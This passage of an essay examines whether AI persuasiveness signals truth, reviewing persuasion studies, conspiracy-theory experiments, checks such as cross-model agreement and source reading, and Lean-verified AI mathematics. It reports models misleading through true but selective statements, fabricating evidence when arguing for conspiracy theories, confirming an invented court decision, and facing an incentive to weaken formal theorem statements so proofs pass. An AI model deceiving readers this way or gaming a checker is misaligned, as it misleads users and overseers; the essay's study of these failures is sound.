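The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under the other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would raise the persuasive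 effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16 per cent to 29.7 per cent.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a rather weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in a conversation may run out of true ones. This is still a problem for readers, because an answer packed with factual claims is more persuasive, while each claim is less likely to be true.

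A study by Lin and colleagues, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found something similar when chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. The American experiment involved 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election, all of whom knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one that favoured Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Facts and evidence persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities did.

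Although the researchers had told the chatbots to keep to the facts, those arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The smaller effect of the pro-Trump chatbot is not clear evidence that accuracy helps persuasion, because Harris voters may have been harder to move.

Neither study can give a likelihood ratio for a conclusion, because "Vote for Harris" and most political opinions are not plainly true or false. The studies show only how accurate the supporting claims were.

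### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers later checked the theories and classified 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position.

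The first three studies used GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version without its safety training, and in the third they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
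|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model moved people about as far towards a probable falsehood as towards a probable truth. In the first study, participants rated its arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), perhaps partly because they had picked theories they already found somewhat credible. A typical change in someone's belief after talking with this model was therefore, by itself, very weak evidence of which side was right.

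Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one, a ratio of about 2.3. That would raise the probability of an even-odds claim to about 70 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and because the average starting belief was 55, which left people slightly more room to move down than up.

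Telling the model to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for the theories by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But when the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. It did so by paltering, or misleading with true statements, which Liang and colleagues had also found in their imaginary shop. For example, a model can mention that a government once ran a secret programme and leave out everything that makes the alleged one unlikely, and checking each claim would not expose the omission.

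In the fourth study, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which the researchers had allowed to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points and lowered it by 17 to 25. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was supposed to promote one. In those conversations, 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 40.7 per cent for Claude, 82.1 per cent for Grok and 88.6 per cent for Gemini. The likelihood ratio therefore depends heavily on the model and its operator's instructions, and readers may not know either.

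After participants had heard the case for a theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, was not followed by further arguments for the theory, and began with an announcement that the earlier arguments were deceptive. People who pick up a falsehood from a chatbot at home seldom have any of these advantages.

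The fourth study also asked participants to write an unpublished social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People whose belief had risen were apparently still reluctant to vouch for the theory in public, rather like Newman's newspaper reader. Their caution is sensible, but it may come as much from fear of looking foolish as from any judgement about the evidence.

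### Models against skilled persuaders

The super-persuasion argument also predicts that models will far outdo people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments in which models or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. The debaters helped choose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research on them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. They beat members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

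The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This did not make them significantly more persuasive. The model normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

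The restriction also reduced the number of checkable claims in the model's conversations from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the model's advantage probably comes from how much information it provides. That is plausible, but the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

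The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the number of all claims, at 75 per cent. Participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. These readers could therefore infer almost nothing about whether an individual claim was true from how convincing it was. Human persuaders benefited from this too, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans.

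In the last experiment, either a model or a canvasser from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Models can therefore change what people do as well as the answers they give on a rating scale.

Most of the change in opinion did not last, as Plato would have expected of opinions that rest only on persuasion. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

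Models do not beat every form of human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues and found practically no difference in their effects. A professionally made video may be more persuasive than a debater's typed arguments. The first premise of the super-persuasion argument therefore has good support for written conversation, but the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is still some way from persuasive powers far beyond those of people.

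Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with known answers, so their experiment is the closest to the calculation at the start. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy, while a persuader argued for one of the answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, and had to argue for the right answer about half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent.

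Dividing 88.6 by 45.7 gives about 1.9, but this is not the likelihood ratio for Claude's persuasiveness, because people already knew some of the answers. If 70 per cent of them would have answered correctly on their own, a persuader who said nothing would appear to succeed 70 per cent of the time when assigned the right answer and 30 per cent when assigned the wrong one, a ratio of about 2.3.

The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is more useful, because quiz takers were randomly assigned to one or the other. The same division gives about 2.4 for the human persuaders, so a quiz taker's agreement with Claude was a weaker sign that the recommended answer was right than agreement with a human. Claude persuaded people more often than the humans did, by about 10 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers but only 3.5 when arguing for right ones, where there was less room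 for improvement. With equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, these figures imply that people did slightly worse with Claude, the more persuasive source, answering about 71 per cent of questions correctly compared with 75 per cent with a human persuader.

### The optimistic reading

In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford takes the experiments on political issues and elections as good news about human rationality. He points out that the models persuaded by presenting evidence and arguments, as people do, rather than by finding secret psychological tricks, and that messages tailored to the individual worked hardly any better. People who change their minds when they hear new facts, he reasons, are responding to the right sort of thing. He compares models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without making readers believe just anything.

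Supporters of this reading can add that true claims have more facts in their favour. If the charter did ban Sunday markets, there may be council minutes, a newspaper report and a record of the first fine, which would agree because they describe the same event. If there was no ban, an honest advocate will soon run out of facts to cite. Persuasion by facts should therefore favour true claims.

Costello and colleagues' results support this argument, but only when the model has to be honest. The case against the theories was more than twice as effective as the case for them when the model was instructed to be accurate, but the two were about equally effective without that instruction. A model can fabricate minutes and a newspaper report as quickly as it can describe real ones, so the true side loses its advantage if readers can't tell the difference.

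This also helps explain why making up information did not help in the 2025 political experiments, although the freedom to do so seems to have helped models promote conspiracy theories. A model arguing for lower or higher taxes has plenty of true facts to choose from, but one arguing that the moon landing was faked does not.

Stafford also argues that people will stop trusting models that mislead them. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this, since Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, whereas human persuaders did not. But in the first of Costello and colleagues' studies, people trusted AI more after the conversation, and the increase was larger among those the model had argued into a conspiracy theory. They had no way of discovering that it had misled them until the researchers told them. The organiser would probably not find out either unless he opened the charter. Stafford's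 mechanism should therefore work best for answers that people soon test anyway, such as recipes and train times, and worst for obscure history.

The optimists are right that models persuade mainly by supplying apparent facts, and that this favours the truth when the facts are real. But when readers don't know whether the facts are real, current evidence gives them little reason to treat persuasiveness as a sign of truth.

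### Results that would decide the question

None of these experiments measured the likelihood ratio for ordinary use, in which a person asks a question and nobody has told the model which side to take. Researchers could measure it by collecting several thousand such answers to questions that experts can settle but readers know nothing about, such as the meaning of clauses in old charters. They would record each reader's probability before and after reading an answer, and compare the share of true answers that convinced readers with the share of false answers that did. If those shares were 80 and 20 per cent, the optimists would be largely right. If they were 90 and 85 per cent, persuasiveness would be nearly worthless as evidence on those subjects, however accurate the chatbot was overall.

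Repeating this with each new generation of models would test the super-persuasion argument more directly. The argument's second premise would look doubtful if newer models became more convincing when they were right but not when they were wrong. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a hopeful sign, but a model that refuses to lie on request may still make as many mistakes.

The ratio might also improve if people read both sides. Researchers could have one model argue that the charter banned Sunday markets and another argue that it didn't, vary which went first, and tell readers nothing about which was reliable. If readers usually sided with the true claim, an unverified answer would be much less dangerous wherever people could easily get the opposing argument. If they mostly sided with whichever model argued last or made more claims, they would be in the same position as Alexander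 reading Velikovsky and his critics.

A follow-up some months later could compare how much of the persuasive effect remained for true and false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants gave up most of their new opinions within a year, but nobody has compared the true ones with the false. If false beliefs faded faster because they conflicted with what people later saw and heard, a belief's survival would be some evidence that it is true, even if its original persuasiveness was not. False beliefs seem more likely to fade this way when they are about taxes or vaccines, which people keep encountering, than when they are about a clause on Sunday markets that people may never hear of again.

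## What checking adds to an output

An answer that sounds convincing is only slightly more likely to be true, but a reader can also check it. Some checks add far more than others. As with persuasiveness, the likelihood ratio measures how much a check adds, by comparing how often true and false claims would pass it. If false claims would pass nearly as often as true ones, the check adds almost nothing, however long it takes.

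| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | The model tends to give this answer | Whether it is repeating an error |
| Asking a second model | Two models tend to give this answer | Whether both learned the same error |
| Seeing that a cited source exists | The model did not invent the source | What the source says |
| Reading the cited source | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
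| Independent replication | People with other evidence or methods got the same result | Errors that both investigations share |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what its author intended |

This order, from weakest to strongest, is only a rough guide. Formal proof works for mathematics and software, but it can't show that a town banned Sunday markets. For the charter claim, reading the source is about the best check, because the claim is about what the source says.

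### Asking again and asking another model

If the organiser asks the chatbot about the charter again in a new conversation and gets a different clause number, he knows that at least one of the numbers is wrong. *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (Thompson, 2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT changed its verdicts when researchers repeated their questions. Getting the same number twice is less informative, because a model that learned the wrong clause number from a web page will probably repeat it. The ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a court decision it had given him was real. ChatGPT said yes, but the decision did not exist.

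A second model helps more, provided its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the first model gives 100 answers about old charters, of which 50 are true and 50 false. The second confirms 90 per cent of the true answers and 10 per cent of the false ones. It therefore confirms 45 true answers and 5 false ones, so a confirmed answer is 90 per cent likely to be true.

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 false answers come from web pages in both chatbots' training text. The second chatbot confirms all 40 of these and one of the other ten. It confirms 45 true answers and 41 false ones, so an answer that both chatbots give is only about 52 per cent likely to be true. The table adds a third chatbot that behaves like the second.

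| What the other chatbots do | Chance the answer is true, independent errors | Chance the answer is true, 40 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The second confirms it | 90% | 52% |
| The second and third both confirm it | 99% | 50% |
| The second rejects it | 10% | 36% |

When the chatbots share errors, the third chatbot's agreement slightly lowers the probability that the answer is true, because the chatbots sometimes reject true answers but never reject the errors they share. Disagreement still gives the organiser some information, lowering the probability from 50 per cent to 36.

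Real pairs of models probably fall between these two cases. An audit in BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues provides some evidence of shared weaknesses. In February 2025 they asked five chatbots 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm (BMJ, 2026).

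Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the chatbots did not differ significantly overall, and that their answers were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on the other three topics. Someone who gets a poor answer about stem cells from one chatbot may therefore get another from the next, though similar scores do not prove that the chatbots made the same mistakes. The audit is also a poor guide to how often chatbots err today. The researchers worded their questions to push the models towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, and the models are out of date. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists four versions from 2024 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

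The same styles of writing may also influence models. MedBound Times' *AI Medical Chatbots Suggested Rectal Garlic Insertion for Immunity* describes tests in which language models accepted false medical claims in about 32 per cent of neutrally worded prompts, and most often when the claim appeared in a clinical-style hospital note. The organiser should therefore ask the second chatbot a neutral question instead of pasting in the first one's polished paragraph and asking whether it is correct.

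### Citations, sources and replication

Checking that a cited source exists is a quick first step. Tiller and colleagues also asked each chatbot for references on 25 closed-ended questions. Daily Sabah reports that the chatbots returned about 81 per cent of the references requested, but the median score for completeness was 40 per cent, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate and complete list. A reference with a missing page number or a wrong year can still lead to a real study, so the median score does not mean that 60 per cent of the sources were imaginary.

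Schwartz's case shows what can happen when nobody checks an output. Penn Libraries' *Chatting Up ChatGPT* notes that the lawyers did not know ChatGPT's content could be false. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the decisions because he trusted Schwartz. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. This seems right, because the lawyers were vouching for the decisions and could have looked them up in minutes.

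A source can also exist without supporting the claim. Suppose the chatbot cites page 212 of a county history, and the library's catalogue lists the book. Page 212 might describe the neighbouring town's charter, or mention markets only in passing. If the organiser reads the page and finds the ban there, he knows the source supports the claim, but the historian may have copied the date from someone else. The organiser can settle the date by reading the town's own charter.

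Reading the source is less conclusive when the claim is about nature, because the source's result could be due to chance. Suppose a useless herbal remedy has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work in a trial. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if both trials rely on the same faulty blood test, the second may add almost nothing. The same is true of a second chatbot that shares the first one's errors. A replication is informative to the extent that it could have come out differently if the first result was wrong.

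### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument step by step. The most widely discussed tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a theorem and its proof. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems. How persuasive the argument sounds does not affect the result. An author can still leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so a careful user looks for both.

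As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain, the kernel gives mathematical certainty about a narrow claim, namely that this proof establishes this formal statement. Whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant is a separate question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a theorem about continuous functions on a compact set, for example all the numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem is that such a function always reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. A faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point and states:

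there is an x in the set such that, for every y in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x)

If the translator forgets to require that the set be nonempty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers and writes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", the statement is true but trivial, since x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and someone who saw only the theorem's name and the word "verified" would think Lean had checked a much stronger result.

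Lean's conventions can also give a formula a different meaning from the one a mathematician would expect. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. These figures are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, but faulty statements do get into collections that many specialists use.

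Software faults also matter, though less often. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to find depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Models now do much of the translation into Lean, and giving a model credit whenever Lean accepts its code creates an incentive to make the statement easier. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid a model to weaken a hypothesis or replace the claim with a lesser one. If the model can't prove the faithful statement, the instructions require it to mark the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, rather than prove an unfaithful one.

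Even when a formal theorem faithfully translates a claim, proving it does not verify the written argument that comes with the claim. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw Lean accept the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

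The same researchers found a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code for a much more important result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether certain equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The model concluded that solutions can break down in a finite time. One step of the written paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker bound by a somewhat different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If both are right, Lean has verified the theorem but not the paper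 that mathematicians would read to understand it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit does not prevent experts from agreeing on what a particular theorem says.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*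 (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Because one error led to all three withdrawals, a reader who treated the papers as separate evidence for the model's approach would have counted the same evidence more than once.

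The withdrawal rate, three out of 722 or about 0.4 per cent, doesn't show how many manuscripts are wrong, because hardly anyone could have read them in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

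The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the result has a Lean proof, but that almost nobody had understood it the day after the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI system's help to read it. She also complained that it used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply. A Lean proof does not improve the paper's explanation, which was the subject of her complaint.

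Part of OpenAI's work has something close to a replication. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three MIT researchers rushed out a related result after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. They had finished their proof months earlier and posted it on 14 September, so they could not have copied it from the October release. But Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that their proof covers a weaker claim and that, as of 23 October, mathematicians had yet to fully confirm OpenAI's results. The human proof gives OpenAI's stronger claim only a little support, since that claim could be false even if the weaker one is true.

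*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one mathematician asked a second model, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". This verdict was a reason to look more closely, but it was itself unverified and did not refute the result, because a weaker model may also reject a correct proof that it cannot follow.

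Lean also does not check a company's claims about a theorem's importance or originality. Only someone who knows the literature can check whether a result is new. In an earlier release, OpenAI gave Lean proofs for all ten of its results, as its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of problems had missed. He quickly corrected the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

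### Whether readers use a check

Most people who read chatbots' answers are not experts, and a check doesn't help them if they ignore it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this in an experiment with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either highly conversational or much less so. Some people saw only an icon warning that the answer might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it, some could choose to click, and the rest had no way of checking.

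People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this happens because a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the system as a machine that lacks human judgement. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button trusted the answers less. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of people checked when checking was optional.

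The icon's failure is a warning for developers who put "answers may be wrong" under the chat window. The effect of the optional button is harder to interpret, because people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. The compulsory button avoids that problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them more suspicious of both. An experiment that also included true answers could distinguish these effects. The "nearly half" figure also depends on the setting, since people who know they are testing a product and have a button in front of them may check more than someone asking about a rash at home.

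### Relying on other people's checks

The researcher Marvin Kopka says in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* that people without expertise have "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct. They can still rely on someone who has that expertise. If the archivist reads the clause and tells the organiser what it says, the organiser's belief is well founded even though he has not seen the charter. But he needs good reason to think that she checked this claim and would have noticed if it was false. LoDuca relied on his general trust in Schwartz, which was little evidence that anyone had checked these particular decisions.

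OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is a more difficult case. In October 2026 the company said that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is the first half of another famous problem. It asked five physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. The Lean code ran to about a million lines, and the physicists did "not claim to fully understand" the unpublished written proof of 1,147 pages, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

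A reader who knows this can reasonably believe the theorem. The computer checked the steps and the physicists checked what the statement meant, so together they covered the two main ways the result could be wrong. The physicists' limited understanding of the written proof is little reason to doubt the theorem. OpenAI chose them, which is a reason for others to compare the statement with the problem too, and they can because the committee published the code. But a reader who believes that five physicists have understood the proof has misjudged his grounds. In Kant's terms, he is persuaded of that, even though the theorem may be secure.

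Publishing a claim allows others to check it, but does not show that anyone has. OpenAI published its Lean code for Navier–Stokes, but *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement by 20 September that any outsider had run the code, examined its axioms and confirmed that it stated the right problem.

How much a reader can infer from the absence of reported errors depends on how likely it is that anyone looked for them. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who examines it has a 95 per cent chance of finding and reporting an error if it is false. If there is a 60 per cent chance that someone has examined it, the probability that a false claim has no reported error is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43, and a reader who hears of no error should be about 70 per cent sure that the claim is true. If the chance that someone has examined it is only 10 per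 cent, he should be just 52 per cent sure. Most manuscripts in a pile of 722 are closer to the second case, and the town's market clause is closer still.

### When checking costs more than generating

On average, each result in the October release used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The list of abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo told reporters that just going through it was overwhelming, according to Infobae. If an expert needed 40 hours for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Experts can share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any one result. Mowshowitz relays the complaint in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that there were too few mathematicians to process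 AI-generated results even before this release.

When producing claims takes so much less work than checking them, a growing share stays unchecked. Experts will probably check famous problems and readable papers first. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Deleting them would be sensible for a busy person, even if some of the proofs were right. Correct results may then go unread for years because they arrived among so many others.

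One remedy is for those who make the claims to do more of the checking. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This follows the same principle as Castel's ruling and is fair, since the company has the computers and gains the publicity. But people still need to read the statements, even with Lean proofs. Three specialists agreed to lead the examination of October's disproof of another long-standing conjecture, which two of them had proposed in 1999. Inc. Russia reports that they also asked how the profession should credit those who verify and explain AI-generated results. The question is practical because mathematicians build careers by proving theorems and get little recognition for confirming someone else's.

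Experts could also check a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs. If they found serious errors in five out of 50, the best estimate of the error rate would be 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 22 per cent. Before opening an unexamined manuscript from the same group, a reader could then be roughly 90 per cent sure that it had no serious errors. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts can't support this calculation, because he chose them by subject and was judging their relevance.

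Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well, because he thinks that is how open science works. Those failures would also help readers judge the proofs that no one has checked. Readers would have more reason to trust these if the model usually reported that it had found no proof than if it often produced a confident proof that OpenAI's own checks then rejected.
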